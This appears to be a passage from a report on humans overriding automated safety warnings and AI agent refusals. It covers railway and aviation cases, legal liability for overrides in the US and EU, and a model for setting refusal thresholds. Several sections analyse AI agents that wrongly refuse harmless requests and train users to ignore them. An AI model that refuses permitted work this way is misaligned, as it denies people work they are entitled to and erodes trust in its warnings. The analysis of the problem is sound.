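Network Rail, which runs the track, barred the company from using it for about five weeks in April and May 2015. In October, another of the company's firemen cancelled a TPWS brake demand near Doncaster by switching the equipment off and on again, to save time. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), then banned the company's steam trains until the company had fitted protection against tampering. In February 2016, ORR banned all the company's trains from the main line. It lifted the ban about six weeks later, after the company promised changes to its management.

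The company and the driver pleaded guilty to safety offences. The court fined the company £200,000, ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs, and gave the driver a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months, according to ORR's *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016). The fireman who opened the valve was not a defendant.

West Coast Railways now had to analyse at least one recording a year for each driver, and it began recording the numbers on the valve seals. A new industry standard required future warning horns to be at least 10 decibels louder than the noise in the cab, but kept the maximum at 95 decibels. RAIB pointed out that steam crews could still miss a horn that met the standard.

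### The collision over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions. A computer in each aircraft exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At high altitude, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, at about 35 seconds. The two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

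On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane, both controlled by an air traffic centre in Zurich, were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, give the timings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
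| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed the instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

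The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. When a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had spoken seven seconds before TCAS issued its instruction, and the BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not. He didn't know he was contradicting TCAS, because it sent its instructions only to the cockpits.

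The crew's manuals were unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing crew had learned to follow TCAS whatever the controller told them. Each crew did roughly what its training had prepared it to do, and their combined actions led to the fatal collision.

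The controller was also covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. The telephones were down, so a German controller who could see the danger was unable to reach him. The controller working alone would have had to give his instruction at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated.

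#### Why crews must now follow TCAS

A near-collision in January 2001 had already shown the danger of flying against a TCAS instruction. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS instructed them to climb, while another airliner descended on its own TCAS instruction. The crews swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan published its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

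ICAO then tightened its procedures, effective November 2003. Crews must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

This rule strongly favours the machine, for reasons specific to TCAS. The system issues an instruction only when normal separation has already failed. A crew has about half a minute to respond, which leaves no time to consult anyone. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, while a controller may not know what either crew has been told to do. Obeying a false alarm usually just changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet. A doctor facing a drug alert often has time to check, may have information the software lacks, and can harm the patient by obeying. The aviation rule is therefore a poor model for most clinical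 refusals, though it might suit an AI agent that coordinates several machines within seconds.

Engineers also changed TCAS to cope better when a crew disobeys it. A version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which one crew has gone the wrong way and both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

#### Who answered for the collision

Skyguide, which ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth received a fine. The controller never stood trial. A man who lost his wife and two children in the collision had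 killed him in 2004.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Was the machine right? | Legal outcome | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Wrong to withhold Versed, right to withhold vecuronium | Nurse convicted | Vecuronium off the override list |
| San Francisco | Yes, about the dose | No prosecution described | Fewer low-value alerts |
| Wootton Bassett | Yes, about the red signal | Driver and company convicted | Checks on recorders and seals |
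| Überlingen | Yes | Four Skyguide employees convicted | Clear priority for TCAS |

The punishments were not proportional to the harm. The train driver received a suspended prison sentence although nobody was hurt, while the overdose that gave a boy a seizure apparently led to no charges. Intention explains some of this, because the driver knew he was breaking a rule and the staff in San Francisco never meant to give 38 tablets. But Vaught didn't mean to give vecuronium either, and a jury convicted her. Whether someone died, which country the case was in and what the prosecutor chose to do probably mattered too, but four cases are too few to separate their effects.

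Prevention did not depend on punishing anyone, either. ICAO changed its rule four years before the Skyguide convictions, and the hospitals' changes did not require a trial. At West Coast Railways, a fireman cancelled the brakes again months after the first suspension. Prosecution may still deter other companies, but we can't measure that from these cases.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, and often the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

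Of the four, Vanderbilt fits Elish's idea most closely. The nurse, Vaught, lost her career and was convicted of a crime, while the hospital kept its Medicare payments and faced no charges, even though it had put a paralysing drug on the override list and had no scanner where she gave it. But Vaught had more control than Elish's idea implies, because she could have read the name on the vial and no fault in the cabinet prevented her from doing so. She deserved some blame, but she should not have carried nearly all of the criminal blame.

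The Wootton Bassett case fits badly. The driver chose to break a rule he knew, and the court punished his employer as well. The fireman, who was nearest to the valve, wasn't prosecuted. The San Francisco case fits even worse, because a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse could all have been blamed, yet Wachter's account puts most of the blame on the system.

After the Überlingen collision, a court convicted managers for the conditions in which the controller worked, which is nearly the opposite of what Elish describes. Yet a bereaved man held the controller, the nearest surviving human, responsible and killed him. People outside the courts also assign blame, and a fair verdict may come too late to protect those they blame.

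The idea also needs adjusting for overrides, because Elish is mainly concerned with people who take the blame when automation fails, and in most of these cases the automation gave a correct warning. The person looks worse because there is a record of the warning they ignored. The failures were in the setup around the machine, where drivers couldn't hear a horn, manuals contradicted each other and alerts looked alike.

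An AI agent's log could have the same effect. It would show a correct refusal, the time and the name of the person who overrode it, but it might not show that the agent had wrongly refused the same person 20 times that week, or that everyone in the department overrode the agent. RAIB needed only three extra days of data to show that the steam crew's bypass was common practice. After an accident involving an agent, investigators should ask for records of its earlier refusals and other users' overrides before deciding how much to blame one person.

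## Legal rules on who is liable and what must be recorded

Prosecutions like the nurse's in Nashville are rare. A patient hurt after an override is more likely to seek compensation, and the result depends on the laws on negligence and defective products and on any contracts the hospital has signed.

### How a negligence claim works

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. In England the patient has to prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that each is more likely than not.

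Doctors owe their patients a duty, so the dispute is usually about breach and causation. A claim can fail on causation even when the override was plainly wrong. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 patients who take co-trimoxazole with warfarin have a serious bleed, and 2 of those 5 would also have bled on the alternative antibiotic. The override accounts for 3 of the 5 bleeds, so it probably caused any given one. If 3 of the 5 patients would have bled anyway, the override accounts for only 2 of the bleeds. The claim would then fail if those figures were the only evidence, even though the doctor was just as careless.

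The patient's lawyer might find the missing blood test easier to challenge than the prescription. Doctors sometimes have good reason to give the two drugs together, but a doctor who chose "will monitor" can hardly argue that monitoring was unnecessary. The patient would still have to show that a test would have revealed the danger in time.

### Whether rejecting a correct warning is a breach

Under the 1957 English case Bolam, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. Under the 1997 case Bolitho, that opinion must also have a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies both cases to AI and argues that doctors do not breach their duty merely by rejecting advice from a system that is right more often than they are.

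The argument is that negligence concerns a particular doctor and patient, while accuracy figures describe averages. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the specialist who overrode it. It may also do worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups that its training data left out. In Berz's scheme, a doctor has to justify rejecting the advice only under these conditions:

- Regulators have approved the system, and it suits the patient and the task.
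- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, has endorsed it, or the profession has come to rely on it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave this advice.

Even then, a doctor who rejects the advice is not automatically negligent, but does need a clinical reason. Berz would not accept mere unease or anecdotes as grounds for declining to use an endorsed tool, and presumably neither would justify rejecting the tool's advice.

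The opposing view is that a reliable warning changes what a reasonable professional does. Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, expect malpractice law to require the use of diagnostic machines in some fields once the machines are demonstrably better than doctors. English courts have already rejected medical opinion that defended skipping an available test in cases where even a small chance of serious harm made that decision illogical.

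A warning also gives the doctor information, and courts hold professionals to what they actually know, even if an ordinary colleague would not have known it. Courts weigh the size and seriousness of a risk against the burden of avoiding it. Checking a chart takes a minute and a bleed can be fatal, so a reasonable doctor would nearly always look into a specific warning of serious harm, whether or not anyone had endorsed the system.

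These points support a duty to consider a warning, which is much weaker than a duty to obey it. Berz nearly agrees, accepting that a reasonable clinician may have to engage with confident advice from a validated system. But the requirement that the doctor understand the advice seems too strict for warnings. If an unexplained alarm had proved right nine times in ten, a doctor who ignored it without checking anything would be hard to defend.

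Whether a warning can create a duty makes little difference to the doctor in the warfarin case. The interaction is well known, so a competent doctor should have guarded against it without a warning. The question matters most when the AI detects something the doctor could not reasonably have found alone.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether overriding a correct AI warning is negligent. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in health care and elsewhere. The most relevant decisions concern patients harmed after a clinician consulted software.

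In Sampson v. HeartWise (2023), physicians followed an incorrect software result rather than overriding a correct one. A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. If doctors must question a normal result, they arguably should not be free to ignore a warning either, but this is an inference from the case, not a ruling.

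Mello and Guha also found that courts appear not to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about an ordinary drug alert could therefore affect claims about AI agents, even if the agents' warnings are right far more often.

For now, American malpractice law gives doctors more reason to follow standard care than to follow AI. A doctor who rejects an AI system's unusual suggestion and gives standard care will rarely be liable, even if the suggestion was right.

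### The warfarin case, party by party

In the warfarin case, one hospital was probably both the doctor's employer and the agent's deployer. These roles carry different kinds of liability and can be held by different organisations, for example when a staffing agency employs the doctor.

| Party | What the patient could argue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Prescribed a known dangerous combination and arranged no blood test | The patient might have bled anyway |
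| Employer | Must pay for its employee's negligence | The doctor may be an independent contractor |
| Deployer | Chose a soft stop and did not check that monitoring took place | A harder block could have harmed other patients |
| Developer | Made a danger too easy to dismiss | The agent was right, and the doctor acted without it |

An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer was careful. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor to patients as its own.

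The claim against the deployer concerns its own decisions, and the patient's lawyer could use its records against it. If the log showed that doctors who gave "will monitor" as their reason often failed to order a test, as reviewers found in Boston primary care, the lawyer would ask why the hospital had kept accepting that reason. The hospital could reply that a harder block on the same two drugs delayed treatment for four of 52 patients in Philadelphia.

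The agent's developer is in a strong legal position because the agent declined, named the danger and offered an alternative. The ordering software's developer is more exposed to liability because its product accepted a promise of monitoring without offering to order the test. Mello and Guha describe Lowe v. Cerner, in which a court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

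An American patient would still find it hard to win against either company. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and they expect the patient to identify a specific design flaw. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. That may be easier to prove for the ordering software than for an opaque model, because a safer version of the software would have a button that orders the blood test.

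The hospital and the developers can agree in advance who will pay. Mello and Guha suggest a clause that would make developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Under that clause, the hospital would pay for overriding a correct refusal. A hospital worried about mistaken refusals should make sure the clause counts them as errors in the output.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control agents and take responsibility for them. Anderson says that in most US states the health care provider remains liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

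### Defective products in the EU

European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from an AI system's developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product.

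Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and eight more had published bills, according to the updated tracker by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Most of these countries plan to excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's bill has no such defence.

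The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and, if its very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The agent in the warfarin case probably wasn't defective, because it refused correctly and took no further part. An agent that refused and then drafted the same order when the doctor asked again would be easier to criticise, since a developer can foresee that busy users will insist.

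If the agent was defective, the doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Suppose the patient's losses come to €100,000 and a court considers the hospital 80% responsible. The patient can still collect the full €100,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover €80,000 from the hospital under national law. But if the person who overrode the refusal was also the one hurt, a court may reduce the award or refuse it.

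The law also treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or puts its own name on someone else's. It may do the same if the hospital substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control. Penda relaxed the standard for some red alerts by rewriting its prompt. A European hospital that did this to another company's agent might take on the manufacturer's liability if the change added a risk the developer had not foreseen.

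None of this makes it easier to sue a doctor or hospital for negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. The directive's drafters saw no special difficulty in cases where a clinician acts on AI advice. Berz disagrees because clinicians often can't examine the reasoning behind that advice. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

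### Agents that refuse too often

If the agent had wrongly refused the same doctor 20 times that week, the doctor or the hospital's lawyers could argue that the developer had taught its users to ignore refusals and should share the blame.

The argument is fair in principle. A developer can measure how often its agent refuses harmless requests and, given the evidence on alert fatigue, can foresee that people will stop taking the refusals seriously. In the EU, a lawyer could add that a safety feature no longer serves its purpose once users have learned to ignore it.

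Causation is again the weak point, because it depends on what this doctor would have done with a better agent. Suppose doctors override 75% of correct refusals from an agent that refuses too much, and 40% from one that seldom errs. Then 35 of every 75 overrides, or 47%, are due to the excessive refusals. That falls just short of the balance of probabilities, which requires more than 50%, even though the developer's design nearly doubled the number of dangerous overrides. A doctor who never looked at the refusal, or who would have prescribed the drug anyway, would have an even weaker case.

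This argument might help the hospital more than the patient. Once a court has found the hospital liable, the hospital can ask the developer for a contribution, and a court can assign the developer a modest share of the loss. The patient has less reason to raise the point, because a claim against the hospital is simpler.

Courts should take the argument seriously. If they don't, developers have a legal reason to make their agents refuse too often, because patients are less likely to trace an injury to a drug they never received than to one they took.

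### Clicking to accept liability

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a scheme in which a user who overrides certain refusals must prove their authority and agree to assume liability. A developer could reduce this to a checkbox that reads "I accept responsibility for this action". The effect of ticking it depends on who later makes a claim.

A user's click to override a refusal can work as a contract with the developer. If a business customer agrees to cover the developer's losses from an override, a court may well enforce the promise. An employee's click is less certain to be binding because the employer, such as a hospital, usually has the contract with the developer, and the employee, such as a doctor, may have no authority to add terms to it.

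A user who ticks the box cannot give up the patient's claim against the developer, because the patient has agreed to nothing. The European Union directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person, even if that person is the user who ticked the box. A court could still count the override as that user's own fault.

In the United States, a contract can affect a patient who did not sign it. In Sampson, the court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision. The developer also did not count as a healthcare provider under state law. A click at the moment of override could strengthen a developer's argument that it was not responsible for the decision.

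A doctor who clicks to agree to cover the developer's losses could have to pay them personally, because many professional insurance policies exclude liability that the policyholder has taken on by contract. The click may also be used against the doctor, since it is good evidence that they saw the AI system's refusal.

Financial agents are different, because the customer is often the only person who loses money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The new EU rules would not change this, since they cover injury and damage to property or personal data but not lost money. If such an agent declined a risky transfer and the customer insisted, the customer's click to accept the loss could settle who bears it, subject to consumer and banking law.

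### California and Utah

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and other people's fault.

The law would make little difference in the warfarin case, because a human wrote the prescription and the developer would blame the doctor rather than the machine. It would matter more if an agent refused, was told to continue and then did something nobody asked for, because neither the developer nor the hospital could avoid liability by blaming the agent.

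Utah is testing the use of AI in prescribing. Doctronic, a company trying out AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and he sees the insurance as a sign that more technology companies may accept part of the risk.

Insurance helps make money available, but it does not determine who was at fault. If the software correctly declined to renew a drug, a doctor prescribed it anyway and the patient was harmed, the claim would probably fall on the doctor's insurer, because Doctronic's product had given the right answer. If the software wrongly declined and the patient went without a necessary drug, the company would be the more natural defendant. A state that approves such a pilot could require the company and the doctors to agree in writing who is liable in each case before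 the first patient takes part.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules on overriding AI and keeping records, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in hiring, credit and policing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties in July. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, now start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

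The table lists the duties that apply most directly to overrides, taken from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the Act, the "provider" is usually the developer.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Enable human overseers to disregard, override or reverse the system's output | Provider |
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider |
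| State the system's accuracy in the instructions | Provider |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Deployer |
| Report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | Deployer |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Both |

The Act protects the ability to override a system's output "as appropriate and proportionate". If a refusal counts as an output, a developer could have trouble justifying a hard stop that left a doctor with no way to treat the patient. But a doctor can disregard a refusal without making the agent do the task, so an agent that declined to draft an order but left the doctor free to type it would probably comply with the Act.

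The Act also includes a warning to overseers about relying too much on AI (automation bias), but none about dismissing the system when it is right. In the drug-alert studies, inappropriate overrides were at least as well documented as overreliance, so hospitals should train staff on both.

The logging duty is of limited use for investigating overrides. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act does not list what each entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A hospital could therefore comply without recording who overrode a refusal or why. A prescription typed by hand after a refusal might not appear in the agent's log.

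Six months is also too short because, under the new product liability rules, a patient has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. If a patient started a claim after two years, the hospital could already have lawfully deleted the log, unless national law required it to keep the log for longer. Hospitals would do better to keep records of refusals and overrides for as long as they keep the patient's other records.

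### Override logs in court

Like a written reason, a log can help either side. It might show that the doctor went ahead 20 seconds after the refusal, which suggests that nobody checked anything. Or it might show that the agent had often refused the same doctor by mistake.

An English court may hold a missing record against the party that failed to produce it, and Berz uses two cases to show when. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), an employer had failed to make the noise measurements the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan (2012), a party failed to produce a call log, but the court refused to hold this against it because nobody had shown a duty to keep the log. A clear legal duty to record overrides would therefore help patients even if the hospital had breached it.

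The developer may hold the most useful records, especially of mistaken refusals. Under the European Union directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. This rule helps only people who claim that a product was defective. A doctor defending an ordinary negligence claim may need the same records just as much, but would have to rely on national rules to get them. A hospital can avoid this problem if its contract with the developer requires access to the refusal logs.

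A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals keep certain safety analyses out of court, but it does not protect the patient's medical record. A committee's discussion of an override may therefore stay confidential, while a jury can see the reason the doctor typed into the record. Hospitals should still keep the reasons where colleagues can see them, and lawmakers could help by ensuring that doctors who record an honest reason are no worse off than if they had written nothing.

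### Protecting reasonable overrides

Fear of liability can lead hospitals to keep low-value alerts, which add to alert fatigue. A hospital may worry that if it switches off an alert for a rare drug interaction, a patient will later suffer that interaction and sue. In the early 2010s Susan Ridgely and Michael Greenberg, of the American research organisation RAND, argued that an agreed list of serious drug interactions could reduce both the number of alerts and the legal risk. A law could build on such a list by protecting clinicians who override alerts that experts consider unimportant, and hospitals that turn those alerts off.

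A list of this kind works for fixed rules, because the same two drugs always produce the same alert. It would not work well for an AI agent, whose refusal may depend on the whole record and may never recur in the same form. Protection for overriding an agent would have to depend on what the doctor did, and a reasonable test would be whether the doctor recorded a reason specific to the patient at the time and carried out any monitoring they promised. The doctor in the warfarin case would fail this test, while the doctor whose patient had stopped taking warfarin would pass, even if the chart was out of date.

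Doctors might learn to write reasons that satisfy lawyers, or ask a language model to write them. A court would still have to judge whether the reason was sound, so the protection would change the court's starting point without guaranteeing the result. For the most dangerous refusals, a second opinion is harder to fake than a written reason. Berz suggests sending serious disagreements between doctor and machine to another person for review. A colleague's recorded agreement would also help show that responsible doctors accept the decision.

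Tanner reports that the American Medical Association takes a broader position: responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent harm, rather than falling automatically on physicians. For overrides, this would divide responsibility according to what each party can know. The doctor is best placed to know that a patient has stopped taking a drug. The hospital can see whether its doctors do the monitoring they promise, and the developer can see how often its agent refuses harmless requests. In the warfarin case, the doctor and the hospital would bear most of the responsibility. The developer would bear some only if the agent's earlier refusals had given the doctor good reason to start disregarding them.

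## Using override data to set thresholds

A hospital or developer that keeps records of refusals and overrides can use them to adjust the *threshold*, the estimated risk at which the system starts to refuse. With a higher threshold, the system makes fewer mistaken refusals but allows dangerous actions more often. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error causes and on what people do after a refusal.

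### The basic rule

Suppose an agent can estimate *p*, the chance that a requested action is dangerous, meaning that a well-informed reviewer would say it should not go ahead. *H* is the average harm when a dangerous action proceeds, including the many cases in which nobody gets hurt. *D* is the harm from blocking a safe action, such as a delay in treatment. To begin with, assume that people accept every refusal.

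If the agent carries out the request, the expected cost is *pH*. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is better when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 100 and *D* is 2, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. At that risk, 98 of every 100 refusals would block a safe action, but stopping the two unsafe ones would roughly make up for those delays. If delay is more serious and *D* is 20, the threshold rises to 16.7%. An agent therefore needs different thresholds for different requests, such as an urgent antibiotic and a sleeping pill.

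Override data can't supply *H* or *D*, because these are judgements about how bad each outcome is, and the people who make them may benefit from a particular answer. Medicare is testing AI in six states for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before it is given. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. A vendor paid this way earns more if it treats *D* as small.

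### Adding overrides

In practice people override some refusals. Let *a* be the share of correct refusals that they override and *b* the share of mistaken ones. Let *f* be the burden of each refusal in time and irritation, whether or not they override it.

A refusal now prevents harm only when the action is dangerous and the person heeds the refusal. It blocks a safe action only when the person gives up on it. Refusing is worthwhile when:

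*p*(1 − *a*)*H* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*D* + *f*

Solving for *p* gives the new threshold:

*p* > [(1 − *b*)*D* + *f*] / [(1 − *a*)*H* + (1 − *b*)*D*]

In this example, *H* is still 100, *D* is still 2, *f* is 0.5, and people override 95% of mistaken refusals. If they also override 70% of correct ones, the threshold is 2.0%, almost the same as under the basic rule. Overrides make correct refusals less useful and mistaken ones less harmful, and here the two effects nearly cancel. If people override 90% of correct refusals, the threshold rises to 5.9%. At 99% it is 54.5%, because refusing then prevents very little harm.

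By this reasoning, the more carelessly people override, the less the system should warn them, so the patients of careless doctors get the least protection. The reasoning holds only if *a* stays constant, and the evidence on alert fatigue suggests that it may not. People may take an agent's refusals more seriously when it refuses less often. If *a* then fell back to 70%, the best threshold would be 2.0% again, and lowering the threshold to that level might push *a* back up. A deployer should therefore change the threshold in small steps and measure *a* and *b* again after each one. It should also measure them on borderline refusals, since people probably override those more often than obvious ones.

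The other response to a high *a* is to make the refusal harder to override. A hard stop sets both *a* and *b* to zero. The table shows which option leads to the smallest loss at each level of risk, using the same values of *H*, *b* and *f*.

| Cost of blocking a safe action | Correct refusals overridden | Carry out the request | Refuse, but allow an override | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | Below 2.0% | 2.0–2.6% | Above 2.6% |
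| 2 | 90% | Below 2.5% | Never | Above 2.5% |
| 20 | 70% | Below 4.8% | 4.8–21.3% | Above 21.3% |
| 20 | 90% | Below 13.6% | 13.6–17.4% | Above 17.4% |

When blocking a safe action does little harm and people override nearly every correct refusal, the agent should either do the task or block it with no option to override, because an overridable refusal is never the best choice. When blocking a safe action does a lot of harm, overridable refusals are the best choice in many more cases. Deployers should be wary of assuming that blocking does little harm, because a hard stop can delay treatment by days, as one did in Philadelphia.

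### Why an override is weak evidence of a mistake

An override should not automatically count as evidence against the refusal, as the drug alerts at University Hospitals Leuven show. Pharmacists there review doctors' overrides of "very severe" interaction alerts, and Van De Sijpe and colleagues report the results for each pair of drugs.

| Drug pair | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides reviewed | Pharmacist recommended a change |
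|---|---|---|---|
| Two blood thinners (factor Xa inhibitor and another) | 92.4% | 7,216 | 1.1% |
| A drug and another that speeds its breakdown | 92.4% | 107 | 17.8% |
| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) and a carbapenem antibiotic | 88.9% | 63 | 15.9% |
| A statin and certain antibiotics | 86.6% | 477 | 12.6% |
| Droperidol or pimozide and certain antibiotics | 43.4% | 57 | 0% |

Doctors overrode the alerts in the first two rows at the same rate, but pharmacists objected about 16 times as often in the second row. A hospital that loosened its alerts in order of override rate would treat these two alike. It would leave the last alert unchanged, even though pharmacists found nothing to correct in any of the overrides of that alert they reviewed.

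Asking users does not settle where to set the threshold either. In a survey of doctors in Leuven, 56 named the alert about two blood thinners as the least useful and 53 named it among the most useful. Both groups had a point. The alert is usually false because one drug is replacing the other, but it matters a great deal when the patient is taking both. Raising the threshold would suppress it in both situations. Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend a separate time window for each drug pair, which would remove many of the false alarms and keep the useful warnings. When a system refuses too often, its developer should check whether it lacks information, such as timing, before changing the threshold.

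An override can also be part of the design. In Texas, the AI in the Medicare pilot approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests the AI had not approved. These percentages don't show whether the AI was far too strict or was correctly passing uncertain cases to a person.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

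Since overrides are a poor guide, a developer might prefer to learn from patient outcomes, but an action's outcome is known only if the action went ahead. If a doctor accepts the agent's refusal and prescribes a different antibiotic, nobody finds out whether co-trimoxazole would have caused a bleed. People's earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have a known result, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*.

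Collecting more override data doesn't solve the problem, because the refusals people override differ from the ones they accept. People are more likely to override when they have good reason to think the action is safe, such as knowing that the patient has stopped taking warfarin. Harm is therefore rarer after overrides than it would be if every refused action went ahead. A developer who looked only at overrides would underestimate the danger and set the threshold for refusal too high.

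Doctors' follow-up care after an override can also make the outcome data misleading. Suppose doctors who prescribe the two drugs together order a blood test the next day and adjust the warfarin. Few of their patients bleed, so a model trained on those outcomes will rate the combination as safe, even though it is safe only with the test, which the next doctor may not order.

A deployer can fill some of the gap by running the system in hidden mode, as Penda did, and letting everything go ahead, though this is hard to justify for the most dangerous requests. If patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random, the deployer can also compare a doctor who overrides nearly everything with one who overrides little. The outcomes of the first doctor's patients give some idea of what would have happened to the second's if that doctor had overridden more often. The comparison is unreliable if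 the first doctor is also better at monitoring.

The most practical method is to have reviewers judge the decision from the facts available at the time. They can do that whether or not the action went ahead.

### A worked audit

Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 requests in a month, and people override 900 of the refusals and accept the other 100. Reviewing all 1,000 would take too long, so reviewers randomly select 50 overridden refusals and 50 accepted ones. They judge that the agent was right to refuse in 5 of the 50 overridden cases and 40 of the 50 accepted ones.

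| | Refusals | Correct in sample | Estimated correct | Estimated mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 900 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 90 | 810 |
| Accepted | 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **170** | **830** |

The weighted estimate is that 17% of the agent's refusals were correct. Adding the samples together without weighting gives 45 out of 100, which is far too high because the reviewers sampled half of the accepted refusals but only one in 18 of the overrides. Using the overrides alone gives 10%, which is too low.

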